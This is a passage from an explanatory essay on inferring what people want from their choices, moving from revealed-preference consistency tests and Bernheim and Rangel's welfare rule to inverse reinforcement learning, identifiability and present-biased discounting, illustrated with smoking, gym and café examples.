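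The Dutch experiment contained a similar case. A participant who puts all her points into the first account every time is perfectly consistent. But on some budgets she could have had 100 points in the second account instead of 50 in the first, with the same chance of payment. To catch such mistakes, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of every choice, with the accounts swapped, and scored the combined list. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. The mirror images are useful only if people should care about the money and not about which account it comes from. That is very plausible, but it is an assumption about what people want and does not follow from GARP.

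Sensible people can also fail consistency tests. Amartya Sen describes a dinner guest who would like an apple but takes nothing if only one is left in the bowl, because taking the last one would be rude. If there are two, she takes one. Adding the second apple reverses her choice between the first apple and nothing, which violates the weak axiom. Similarly, a guest who wants as much cake as she can politely take may choose the second-largest slice. If someone adds an even larger slice, she will choose the one that used to be the largest.

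Economists call such choices menu-dependent. They can result from manners or from information the menu conveys. A patient who would choose pills over surgery may choose surgery when the doctor adds an experimental drug to the list, because she infers that her illness is serious. In a consistency test, the guest and the patient look as confused as Ana. Caliari (2026), in *On the relation between rationality and consistency*, found that less sophisticated participants often followed simple rules and so looked consistent, while more sophisticated ones deliberately randomised and looked inconsistent.

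We could make the guest's choices consistent by describing her options more fully, as "the last apple" and "one of two apples". The same device made the choices in Thoma's coffee and tea example consistent. But Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, point out that if we put every feature of the situation into the description, each option is available only once. Choices then cannot contradict one another, but we also cannot use them as a guide in a new case.

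### Ranking options only where choices agree

Bernheim and Rangel accept that some choices will conflict and try to use the rest. They separate the menu, M, from what they call an ancillary condition, d. This is a feature of the situation that may affect what someone chooses but that an official choosing on her behalf should ignore, such as the order of the options, which one is the default, or when she decides. Let C(M, d) be the set of options she is willing to choose from menu M under condition d. Their rule is then

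x P* y if and only if, for every situation (M, d) in which both x and y are on the menu, y is not in C(M, d).

In words, rank x above y only if she never chooses y when she could have x.

Suppose a delivery service asks Bob at breakfast whether to bring cigarettes that evening, and he says no. In the evening a friend offers him a cigarette, and he takes it. His options are the same both times, to smoke that evening or not, but the ancillary condition changes from planning ahead to having cigarettes at hand. An economist who counts both choices cannot rank either option above the other, because Bob chose each one once. If the economist counts only one of the choices, the ranking depends on which one.

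| Choices that count | Result |
|---|---|
| Both | Neither option ranks above the other |
| Breakfast only | Not smoking ranks above smoking |
| Evening only | Smoking ranks above not smoking |

If Bob never takes a packet at full price when the same packet is available at half price, the rule still ranks the cheaper one higher, whatever the time of day.

Bernheim and Rangel's rule also never produces a cycle, however erratic the person's choices are. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C and C above A. If she were offered all three at once, she couldn't choose B when A was available, C when B was available, or A when C was available. But she has to choose something, so the cycle is impossible. This proof requires the economist to know what she would choose from the full menu as well as from each pair. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that their rule ranks the most options of any rule that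 never places a person's choice below something else on the menu.

Because the rule is so cautious, it may leave many options unranked. In an example based on a well-known experiment, a shopper picks strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. One could say that she is better off with nothing, because she chose it from the full range, or that she is better off with the strawberry jam, because she chose it when the decision was manageable. Bernheim and Rangel think that both views are defensible and that her choices alone cannot show which is right.

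The rule does no better with Sen's guest. Bernheim and Rangel test whether a feature is ancillary by asking whether it changes when somebody else makes the decision. A car's color stays the same whoever chooses the car, but taking the last apple is rude only if the guest takes it herself, not if a host puts it on her plate. Being the last apple therefore seems to be partly ancillary, so the rule doesn't rank having the apple against having nothing, although anyone who knew about her manners could see that she would like the apple.

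### Which choices to distrust

The rule becomes more decisive if the economist discards some choices. Bernheim and Rangel would discard choices in which the person misunderstood the options, and would identify these using evidence other than choices. In one of their examples, a man chooses x when someone describes the options aloud, and y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, we should follow the first choice, because he probably couldn't read the written part. A test of what he knew or a brain scan showing damage to his visual system might also be enough evidence. They also mention American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right, and whose choice to step out therefore doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car.

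On this account, a mistake is a choice that someone makes in a suspect situation and contradicts in situations that are not suspect. The person misunderstood his options, and the economist does not have to assume an inner rational agent whose true wishes the error conceals. Bernheim and Rangel apply the idea to addiction. They cite evidence that repeated drug use disrupts how the brain predicts rewards when a person encounters cues associated with the drug. If the open packet has this effect on Bob, his evening choice rests on a faulty prediction, and the economist should go by his breakfast choice.

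Beshears and colleagues list five warning signs, including defaults and delayed consequences, that cast doubt on many more choices. Their evidence on defaults includes a company where two-thirds of surveyed employees said they were saving too little. A third of these employees planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. It would be odd to treat their unchanged savings rate as a considered choice.

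Complexity seems to discourage people from choosing at all. For every ten funds an employer added to its retirement plan, the share of workers who joined fell by 1.5 to 2 percentage points. When two firms offered a single ready-made option alongside the full range, participation rose by 10 to 22 percentage points. Inexperience also costs people money. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee one month makes them a third less likely to pay it the next. People who were happy to pay for the convenience of settling late would presumably have kept doing so.

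Beshears and colleagues illustrate the effect of marketing with funds that track the S&P 500 index of American shares. These funds hold the same investments, yet some charge about ten times as much as others, and differences in customer service do not explain the gap. Choices with delayed consequences are hard to interpret because they depend on people's forecasts. A household that saves little may care little about its old age, or it may not know that officials expected health spending to rise by 7.2% a year.

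These signs are less demanding than Bernheim and Rangel's standard. Someone can accept a default because it suits her, and nearly every important decision, from training as a nurse to having a child, has delayed consequences. An economist who discarded every choice that carried a warning sign would be left with little but minor choices, such as which ice cream to buy. She would do better to treat the signs as reasons to look for further evidence, such as whether people choose differently once they have experience or have to decide without a default.

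### Whose values?

An economist who discards Bob's choice to smoke in the evening arrives at the ranking that most health officials would like, and a sceptic may suspect that she discarded it for that reason. Other ways of resolving the conflict have the same difficulty. She could follow whichever choice Bob makes more often. *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* proposes a more refined method, which finds the single ranking closest to a person's choices, measuring distance by the loss of welfare. But Bernheim and Rangel object that frequency is a poor guide, because the result depends on what one counts and because a person may think most clearly in a rare situation.

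Asking Bob which of his choices should count doesn't help either, because he has to answer at some particular time. If he answers in advance, he is again choosing at a distance from the cigarette, and whether to trust such choices is the point in dispute. Asking him to choose how to settle that would raise the same problem.

Bernheim and Rangel argue in defence that economists should discard a choice based on facts about what the person understood. For example, we can establish that a room was dark without having any view about x or y. They also want economists to state which choices they have discarded, so that a critic can put them back and see whether the ranking changes. Since the ranking always rests on choices the person made, the economist cannot simply substitute her own tastes.

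This is a good answer when the problem is ignorance, but craving is a harder case. Bob knows what a cigarette is. If the open packet distorts his forecast of how much he will enjoy smoking one, he has misjudged an option, and neuroscientists may be able to confirm that. If the packet only makes him want the cigarette more, he has not misunderstood anything.

The economist also makes a judgement before she discards any choices, when she decides what the options were. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as part of an option, because a meal means something different to a hungry person, but they treat the time of choosing as ancillary. Suppose the packet brings on a craving that Bob did not foresee at breakfast. If the craving is part of the option, as hunger is, he refused a cigarette for an evening without a craving and accepted one for an evening with a craving. Those are different options, so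 his choices are consistent. If the craving is ancillary, he refused and accepted the same option, so his choices conflict. Bernheim and Rangel accept that economists will disagree about what belongs to the option, and claim only that their method shows where they disagree.

Keeping all the choices is not neutral either, because it leaves smoking and not smoking unranked, and a government still has to decide whether to raise the tax on cigarettes. Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman challenge the use of consistency as the standard of rational choice. *Standard rationality versus inclusive rationality* (Fumagalli, 2025) examines their theory of "inclusive rationality". If Rizzo and Whitman are right, Bob's breakfast and evening choices may not need reconciling.

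Beshears and colleagues recommend that governments give advice only when several measures of people's interests agree, leave people free to ignore it, and withdraw when the measures conflict. This policy also rests on a value judgement. They say that if they had to choose between government paternalism and consumer autonomy, they would choose autonomy "without hesitation".

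## Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a method for estimating how much Bob wants a cigarette, which consistency tests do not show. It involves searching for the reward function that would make his behaviour likely under an assumed behavioural model.

### How the inference works

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and a computer searches for the policy that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from observed behaviour. As Steinhardt and Evans explain, the observer starts with a description of the person's situation that leaves out the reward. It lists the states the person can be in, the actions open to them, and the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. For a driver, the states are the possible positions of the car, the actions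 are movements of the controls, and T describes how the car responds. Researchers call such a description a Markov decision process without a reward. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

The observer then records what the person does as a list of states and actions, (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁) and so on. These are samples of the person's policy. To infer the person's wants from the policy, the observer needs a behavioural model, which gives the probability P(a | s, R) that someone with reward function R would take action a in state s. Computing this can be slow, because for every candidate R she has to work out how someone with those wants would plan.

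Bayes' rule then turns the probabilities round:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × P(a₀ | s₀, R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × …

P(R) is how plausible she found R before she started watching. For each action she sees, she multiplies this by the probability of that action under R, so reward functions that made the behaviour likely become more plausible relative to the others. The formula still produces an answer if the behavioural model is wrong.

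### From perfect choice to noisy choice

When Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), they assumed that people always take the best available action. Real people soon break this rule. If Bob sometimes smokes and sometimes abstains in the same circumstances, the only reward functions that fit are those that make him exactly indifferent. Later researchers therefore assumed that people are noisily rational, choosing better options more often but not always:

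P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b))

Q(s, a) is the reward from the action plus the reward the person can expect afterwards, and the sum runs over every available action b. The number β, often called the rationality coefficient, sets how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always picking the best option.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied a version of this idea to whole routes, assuming that a route's probability rises exponentially with its total reward. They chose this form because it has the greatest entropy of all the probability distributions that match how much drivers use each kind of road and turn, so it adds no further preferences. They fitted the model to over 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On trips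 not used for fitting, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. Taxi drivers are a favourable case for the method, since they know their roads and have little reason to regret their routes.

Economists had separately arrived at the same formula in the "dynamic discrete choice" models they have used since the 1980s. Kang (2026) proves that these models are equivalent to maximum-entropy IRL in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*. In the economists' models, people always choose what is best for them, but passing influences that nobody else can see change how attractive each option is. Machine learning researchers attribute the same variation to randomness in the choice itself. Under the usual assumptions about the size and shape of the noise, no record of behaviour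 can distinguish the two explanations. For example, the evenings when Bob abstains could be slips, or they could be evenings when he didn't much want a cigarette.

### The man who smokes nine times out of ten

Suppose Bob smokes on 90% of the occasions when he could, and the observer assumes that he is noisily rational with β = 1. Let S be the total value to him of smoking, including its later effects, and A the total value of abstaining. The formula gives

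P(smoke) / P(abstain) = exp(S − A) = 0.9 / 0.1 = 9,

so S − A = ln 9, or about 2.2. The observer concludes that Bob values smoking more than abstaining.

She becomes confident of this very quickly. Suppose she starts with two equally plausible theories, that smoking is worth 2.2 more to Bob than abstaining, and that it is worth 2.2 less. Each cigarette multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 9, and each abstention divides them by 9. If Bob smokes on nine of the first ten occasions, the odds are 9⁸ to 1, or about 43 million to 1. If she estimates the gap directly, she can place it between roughly 1.5 and 2.9 after 100 occasions, and between 2.13 and 2.26 after 10,000.

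The observer's inference doesn't depend on why Bob smokes. Suppose abstaining is really worth 2.2 more to him than smoking, but a craving he would rather not have adds 4.4 to the pull of the cigarette whenever he decides. He will still smoke nine times out of ten, and the observer will reach the same conclusion with the same confidence. More observations would reduce sampling error, but they wouldn't correct this mistake, which comes from the behavioural model.

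The size of the gap also depends on β, because Bob's behaviour only fixes β multiplied by the gap. If β is 2, the gap is 1.1, and if β is ½, it is 4.4. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, note that researchers often just set β to 1. They recommend measuring β by asking people to pursue a goal the observer already knows and seeing how often they make mistakes. In their simulations, this greatly improved the inferred rewards when choices were very noisy, and it helped even when the errors came from a bias such as short-sightedness. Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low, because an observer who expects few mistakes treats each one as strong evidence of what the person wants.

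Measuring β might make the observer more cautious about Bob, but it could not reverse her conclusion. For any β above zero, the formula implies that someone who smokes 90% of the time values smoking more than abstaining. It allows for random errors that leave the better option more likely, but not for a cause that pushes Bob towards the worse one nearly every time.

### Walking to a closed shop

False beliefs can also bias people's choices in a consistent direction. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes that the walker knew it was closed may conclude that he likes walking.

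Evans and colleagues deal with this by treating the person's beliefs as another unknown. Their program calculates how likely the observed behaviour would be for many possible people, each with their own wants, beliefs, level of noise and tendency to give in to temptation. In one case, a man takes a roundabout route past a closed noodle shop and eats at a vegetarian café. If he was confident that the shop was open, his route is best explained by a strong liking for noodles. If he knew it was closed, that liking can't explain the route, and the observer needs another explanation, such as that he was avoiding a doughnut shop on the direct route.

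They then asked 40 people to explain the same route. One wrote that the man "was heading towards the noodle shop first", found it closed and settled for the café. The three most common kinds of explanation were also the three that scored highest in the program. This is good evidence that the program reasons about other people much as we do, but weaker evidence that it finds out what people want, because the man was imaginary and the program's results were compared only with other people's guesses.

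Treating beliefs as unknown brings back Guala's problem that we need to know a person's preferences to infer his beliefs, and his beliefs to infer his preferences. We can make progress by watching what people do to find things out. In a task that the psychologist Chris Baker and colleagues devised in 2011, a hungry student can see some food trucks but has to walk around a wall to see what is parked behind it. Going to look suggests that he is unsure what is there, and walking away afterwards suggests that he hoped for something else. According to *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023), Baker's model inferred the student's beliefs and tastes together, and its answers closely matched those of human observers. The model in the 2023 paper does this from a single snapshot of the student on his way.

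These programs work only when a researcher has listed every possible belief and want in advance. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, had a language model write the list. The model also estimates how likely each action would be under each hypothesis, and Bayes' rule combines the estimates. In their main test, a diner walks past an open Chinese restaurant until he can see that a Japanese one is closed, then returns to the Chinese one. The sensible conclusion is that he likes Japanese food best and Chinese second.

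The combined method gave this hypothesis a probability of 48.4%. When the researchers asked the same language model, GPT-4o, directly for its conclusion, it gave 1.2%, which is worse than the 5% it would have given by treating all 20 hypotheses as equally likely. With two other ways of prompting, the model became more confident that the diner preferred Chinese food, because he ended up eating it. GPT-4o is now well behind the best models, so current ones may need less help.

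The researchers also tested the method on 300 scenarios in which it had to infer what someone searching a flat was looking for. With GPT-4, it was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 34% for GPT-4 alone and 74% for people. Inferring beliefs and wants together was meant to solve the problem of false beliefs, but when the person in the scenario had one, the method was right only 46.6% of the time, compared with 76.7% for people.

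### Comparing parts of a journey

Another approach is to ask people questions whose answers don't depend on their beliefs. Developers often train AI systems by showing people two short clips of behaviour and asking which is better, but Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, point out that the answer depends on what people expect to happen after the clip ends. In their example, a robot on a grid has to reach some treasure. In one clip it takes a single step to the left-hand edge, and in the other it takes two steps towards the treasure. Someone who thinks the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right, as in some video games, will prefer the first clip. If the grid doesn't work that way, an observer who assumes the person knows this will conclude that they value the left-hand edge for its own sake.

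Marklund and Van Roy instead give each clip the score

r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + V(s_T),

where r is the reward at each step and V(s_T) is the further reward that the person expects from the state in which the clip ends. Mistaken beliefs about the grid affect V, while what the person wants is in r. The observer can separate the two with enough comparisons, because r depends on what happens during the clip and V only on where it ends. If both clips end in the same state, V cancels out and the choice depends on r alone.

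They tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed the robot could pass through the walls. The method recovered the same reward function from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons from each to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of rewards. Using only clips that ended in the same place made learning faster.

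We could ask Bob to compare a week of smoking with a week without, where both weeks leave him in the same health and equally likely to be smoking a year later. His fear of relapse would then not affect his answer. But the choice would be imaginary, and Schmidt and Bijmolt found that people's imaginary choices can be less accurate than their direct statements. Also, if a craving influenced his answer, the method would count that craving as something he wants.

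### Options the person never had

An observer can also be wrong about which options the person had. Suppose Bob likes gum and cigarettes equally, but the shop has gum on only one visit in five. On those visits he buys each half the time, so overall he buys cigarettes 90% of the time. An observer who assumes the shop always has gum will wrongly calculate that Bob values cigarettes more by ln 9.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright wrapping catches her eye. She never notices a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes bright wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. Her behaviour doesn't reveal the robot's mistake, whereas a robot that assumes people have too few options will sometimes discover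 its error when they do something it thought impossible.

To find out which errors do the most harm, Freedman and colleagues simulated people crossing grids that contained lava, and gave a robot a mistaken list of the routes each person could have taken. In most cases the mistake didn't change what the robot did. It did the most harm when the list included the best route, which the person could not take, and left out some routes the person could take. The robot then lost 2.06 points on average, slightly more than the 2 points for reaching the goal, and 24.7 in the worst case. When the list included every route the person could take, but the person could not take the best route, as in the peanuts example, the average loss was 0.23.

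The very large losses arose when the robot drew the opposite of the right conclusion. Suppose a person can choose only between two long routes through lava, and takes the slightly less bad one. If the robot's list of options leaves out the other bad route and includes several short, safe routes that weren't available, the robot infers that she chose the worst route because she prefers long routes and lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving robots a long list of possible options, since a list that includes the other bad route prevents this mistake. But a longer list makes the peanut mistake more likely. A robot could avoid both mistakes by asking the person which options she saw.

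Gelpí and colleagues' method can use what the observer knows about the circumstances. In one scenario, Alice likes Thai and Indian food but eats something else at three meals out of four, because she is ill or nothing she likes is available. The method assigned a combined probability of 37% to two hypotheses that matched her real tastes. The language model on its own assigned them 5%, and assigned 62% to the hypothesis that she likes plain or comforting food.

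### Why several reward functions fit a rational person

More than one reward function will fit a person's behaviour, even if the observer is right about the person's beliefs and options and the person never makes a mistake. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between ambiguity caused by how we write rewards down and ambiguity caused by seeing too little behaviour.

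Suppose a man can drive home by a coast road or an inland road. Let v be how much he values the sea view and t how much he dislikes a minute of driving. The coast road normally takes 20 minutes and the inland road 30, and he takes the coast road. This shows that v − 20t ≥ −30t, or v ≥ −10t. He may love the view, or he may slightly dislike it and take the coast road because it is quicker. Watching him make the same trip for another year would not settle which is true, but watching him when roadworks change the times would.

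| Coast road | Inland road | He takes | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 30 minutes | Coast | v ≥ −10t |
| 40 minutes | 30 minutes | Inland | v ≤ 10t |
| 30 minutes | 30 minutes | Coast | v ≥ 0 |
| 35 minutes | 30 minutes | Inland | v ≤ 5t |

After four kinds of day, we know the view is worth between nothing and five minutes of driving. Each new environment adds a constraint, and only the reward functions that satisfy all the constraints remain. A well-chosen environment can halve the remaining range. Amin and Singh prove that if the observer can design the environments freely, the number she needs grows only logarithmically.

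Some ambiguity remains no matter how many roads he drives. Doubling both v and t, or adding the same amount to the value of every state, changes none of his choices. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in cents instead of dollars. Setting both v and t to zero also fits his choices, and the observer has to rule this out by assumption.

If the person is noisily rational, the observer can also learn from how often he takes each road, but a single environment is still not enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that she needs at least two sufficiently different environments, which could be one person's surroundings at different times. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that two are typically enough to determine the reward function up to an added constant. The choice of environments also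 matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grids with the same features in different layouts. A reward function learned in the first grid works in both, but a reward function learned in the second can fail when the layout changes.

Observing more people can help in a similar way. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines the behaviour of several imperfect people and shows that the set of reward functions that fit can only shrink as data is added. With enough variety, none of them has to be close to perfect. But the observer must state in advance how far each person falls short of the best behaviour, which is hard to judge without already knowing what that person is trying to achieve.

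Bob also faces different environments, such as a price rise, a smoking ban at work or a holiday with friends who don't smoke. By comparing his choices across them, an observer could work out how much he will pay or how much inconvenience he will put up with for a cigarette. But if he is addicted, he will have the craving in all of them, so the estimate will include its strength as well as whatever he values about smoking.

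## When wants change with time

Bob, who turned down cigarettes at breakfast and took one in the evening, may have changed his mind between the two choices. Or he may like cigarettes and want to be healthy as much as he did that morning, but give extra weight to whatever is about to happen. An observer has to tell these two cases apart to know what he wants. People's tastes also change over longer periods, so an observer who pools all of a person's choices may infer preferences that the person never had at any one time.

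### Three ways to discount the future

Most people give a reward less weight the longer they have to wait for it. A discount function d(t) states this weight for a delay of t days, with d(0) = 1. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, write the exponential rule as d(t) = γᵗ and the hyperbolic rule as d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where γ and k are constants. Economists often use a third rule, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, credits to Phelps and Pollak in 1968 and Laibson in 1997. It gives today a weight of 1 and a later day a weight of βδᵗ, so a β below 1 marks down everything after today by the same extra fraction. (This β has nothing to do with the rationality coefficient.)

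Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with a choice between $100 and $110 a day later.

| Rule | $100 now or $110 tomorrow | $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 100 against 104.5: waits | 21.5 against 22.4: waits |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 100 against 55: takes $100 | 3.2 against 3.4: waits |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, δ = 1 | 100 against 77: takes $100 | 70 against 77: waits |

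The hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounters plan to wait for the larger sum, then abandon the plan when the 30th day arrives. The exponential discounter never does this, because moving both payments 30 days into the future multiplies both values by γ³⁰ and leaves their order unchanged. Under any other rule, one more day of waiting reduces a payment's value by a larger share at some delays than at others. We can then choose two payments a day apart, with the earlier one smaller by a share between those two, and the person's preference between them will flip as the dates approach. Robert Strotz published a proof in 1955 that only exponential discounting avoids such reversals.

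Impatience alone doesn't cause these reversals. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.5 takes the $100 today, but would also choose it when deciding 30 days ahead. Present bias is the extra weight people give to immediate outcomes, which makes them abandon their earlier plans. Experiments have found such reversals in people.

### Three people at the gym

Skalse and Abate work through an example with the discount function 1/(1 + t). A woman can buy a gym membership, which costs her 1, or go home. If she buys it, she can then exercise, which costs 16 and brings a benefit of 30 one step later, or go home. Going home is worth 0. Before she buys, the whole plan is worth

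−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

so she prefers it to going home. Once she has the membership, the exercise is immediate and the benefit is one step away, so exercising is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1,

and she would rather go home.

An exponential discounter could not end up in this position. At the start, the plan is worth −1 + γ(−16 + 30γ) to her, which can be positive only if −16 + 30γ is positive. Once she has bought the membership, exercising is worth that same −16 + 30γ to her, so if the plan was worth starting, she will still want to exercise.

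For everyone else, we need to know how they deal with their own inconsistency. A resolute agent keeps to the plan that looked best at the start, so she buys the membership and exercises. A naive agent chooses the plan that looks best now and assumes that she will carry it out. She buys the membership, reconsiders and goes home, having paid 1 for nothing. A sophisticated agent predicts that she would go home, so she values buying at −1 rather than 1 and never buys.

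These three women want the same things and discount the future in the same way. But an observer who assumed exponential discounting would probably conclude that the resolute woman values fitness and the sophisticated one doesn't. To explain the naive woman, he would have to suppose that she made a mistake or enjoys owning a membership.

The sophisticated woman would join if the gym fined members 2 for skipping a session. Once she had joined, exercising would be worth −1 to her and going home −2, so she would exercise. She can predict this, so joining is worth 1 to her again. The fine is a commitment device, an arrangement by which a person restricts or penalises her own later choices. An exponential discounter has no use for one, so seeking out a fine is good evidence that a person expects to be tempted.

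O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, find that sophistication, or foreseeing one's own future impatience, makes people less likely to put off unpleasant tasks but leads them to do pleasant things too soon. Suppose a bottle of wine is worth 3 if its owner opens it today, 5 next year and 9 the year after, and she always gives later enjoyment half the weight of immediate enjoyment. If she is naive and expects to stick to her plan, she compares 3 with 4.5 and decides to wait two years. Next year she compares 5 with 4.5 and opens it. If she is sophisticated, she knows she would open it next year, so she compares 3 today with 2.5 for next year and drinks it today. An observer might wrongly conclude that she doesn't care for mature wine.

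### The doughnut shop and the vegetarian café

Evans and colleagues built these kinds of agent into their program for inferring wants. In one scene, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she had set out for doughnuts, she could have gone to an identical branch closer to where she started. Beth has similar wants but is sophisticated, so she avoids the shop by taking a longer route to the café. If there were no such route, she would go straight to the closer doughnut shop, or walk past the doughnuts to the café if she liked it enough to know she could resist them.

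The program gives every restaurant two rewards, one on arrival and one a step later, so it can represent food that people enjoy and then regret. Suppose a doughnut brings Alice +4 and then −4, the café brings +2 and then +2, and she discounts a reward t steps away by multiplying it by 1/(1 + t). When she sets out, the doughnuts are 5 steps away and worth about 0.1 to her, while the café is 8 steps away and worth about 0.4, so she heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the café is still 3 steps away. The doughnuts are now worth 2 and the café 0.9, so she prefers the doughnuts.

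The program has to infer how steeply someone discounts and whether she is naive, sophisticated or free of present bias, along with her wants and beliefs, to explain her route. It infers from Alice's route that she is either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, she must like the café more than doughnuts overall, because she set out for it, but not by enough to walk past the doughnut shop. Beth's detour makes most sense if her liking for the café and her discounting are in balance, because someone who liked the café far more could have taken the direct route without giving in to the doughnuts.

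In another of Evans and colleagues' experiments, 120 people first saw the character choose the café twice, then rated explanations for either Alice's route or Beth's. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth. When people saw only one route, as in the noodle shop experiment, both they and the program favoured ordinary tastes or a false belief, such as Alice not knowing about the nearer branch, over temptation. Temptation explains her route only if her wants fall within a narrow range, so it needs more support from other evidence.

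In one test, the character ate doughnuts in two episodes and took the long way round to the café in the other. A program that ignored present bias inferred that he preferred doughnuts and treated the detour as a random error. The full program, which allowed for present bias, put the probability that he preferred the café at 0.59, and this probability rose if the program assumed in advance that people make fewer random errors. Of 50 human judges, 54% also thought he preferred the café.

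This agreement is good evidence that people don't assume that someone wants most what he chooses most often. If they did, nearly all would have answered doughnuts. It is much weaker evidence that the program reasons as people do, since 54% is 27 people out of 50, which is hardly distinguishable from an even split. The character was again imaginary, so nobody could check either answer against real wants. The judges may also have brought in their own view that vegetarian food is a sensible choice and doughnuts are a temptation, in which case a program that agreed with them would have reproduced their prejudice. Swapping the signs on the two buildings would test this, but observing real people whose plans and later regrets are on record would be better. Evans and colleagues also call for a standard other than human judgement.

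### Six days of putting it off

Steinhardt and Evans used a simulation to show how quickly the wrong model can mislead an observer. A woman has nine days to finish a somewhat tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1 on any day, finishing brings a reward R, and each day of delay slightly reduces the reward. She does the work on the last possible day. The observer knows the size of this loss from working and has to infer R.

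Someone who discounts nothing and makes no errors would do the task on the first day or never, because waiting saves no work. An observer who assumes that people are rational apart from random noise therefore takes each day of delay as evidence that she doesn't care. After six days, he is very confident that R is too small to justify the work. When she finishes on day nine, he decides that her behaviour was mostly noise, and his estimate of R goes back to roughly where it began. A second observer, who allows for hyperbolic discounting, never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

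We can see why by setting R to 2.5, so that she values the finished paper at two and a half times the effort of writing it. If the reward arrives the day after the work and the discount function is 1/(1 + t), working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her. Working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3, or about 0.33, so she puts it off every morning until the last day, when she does the work because she would otherwise lose the reward.

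But delay is also poor evidence of present bias. The work in the simulation is equally hard every day, but in real life a perfectly consistent person may wait because tomorrow might be easier. In *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2019) study an economist who knows the exact probability that someone finishes a task on each day before a deadline, but not how burdensome or rewarding the task is from day to day. They prove that if this probability never falls as the deadline approaches, the economist can explain it with any degree of present bias, including none, by choosing a suitable distribution of burdens and rewards. The proof covers people who are fully naive or fully sophisticated.

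Assuming a particular distribution makes it possible to estimate present bias, but the estimate may be an artefact of the assumption. Heidhues and Strack simulated someone with no present bias, whose true β is 1. Economists who assumed a distribution with the right mean and variance but the wrong shape would have estimated β at between 0.561 and 0.819. Some of these mistaken models fitted so well that an economist with ordinary data would have had trouble noticing the error.

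Asking the person each day what she would pay to be rid of the task would help. In one of Heidhues and Strack's examples, five days of such answers gave no useful information about β, but twenty days determined it closely if the economist already knew δ. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, consider evidence from facts that change someone's prospects without changing what she gets today. In principle, this evidence is usually enough to determine the discount factors, but the estimates are imprecise because it doesn't capture preference reversals well.

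### Knowing how someone discounts is not enough

Suppose the observer knows exactly how the woman at the gym discounts future rewards, and that she is naive. He watches her make the same choices thousands of times, with some random noise, and wants to know what would be best for her if she gave the future full weight. Even then, two different reward functions predict exactly the same behaviour.

| | She wants to be fit | She likes being a member |
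|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | +1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Later benefit of exercise | +30 | 0 |
| Value of buying, as she sees it at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, as she sees it at the gym | −1 | −1 |
| Best course without discounting | Buy and exercise | Buy and go home |

The noisy model predicts her choices from the differences in value between her options. Going home is worth 0 in both columns, so those differences are identical, and no amount of watching her choose will show which column is right. But a friend who wanted to help her would need to know, because the answer determines whether the friend should push her to use the treadmill or leave her alone.

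Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. Suppose someone discounts by one rule, and an observer wants to know the best policy for her under another. For every reward function she might have, another produces the same behaviour under her rule but has a different best policy under the observer's. This holds for noisy versions of resolute, naive and sophisticated agents, however much data the observer has.

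The proof assumes that the situation will end within a fixed number of steps. If the two rules give different weights to a reward one step away, the ambiguity arises in every such environment where the person can affect her chances of reaching at least one later state, which is nearly all of them. The weights differ in this way at the gym, since she gives the next step half weight and the observer gives it full weight. If the rules differ only after the next step, the theorem guarantees the ambiguity in at least one environment, but not in all.

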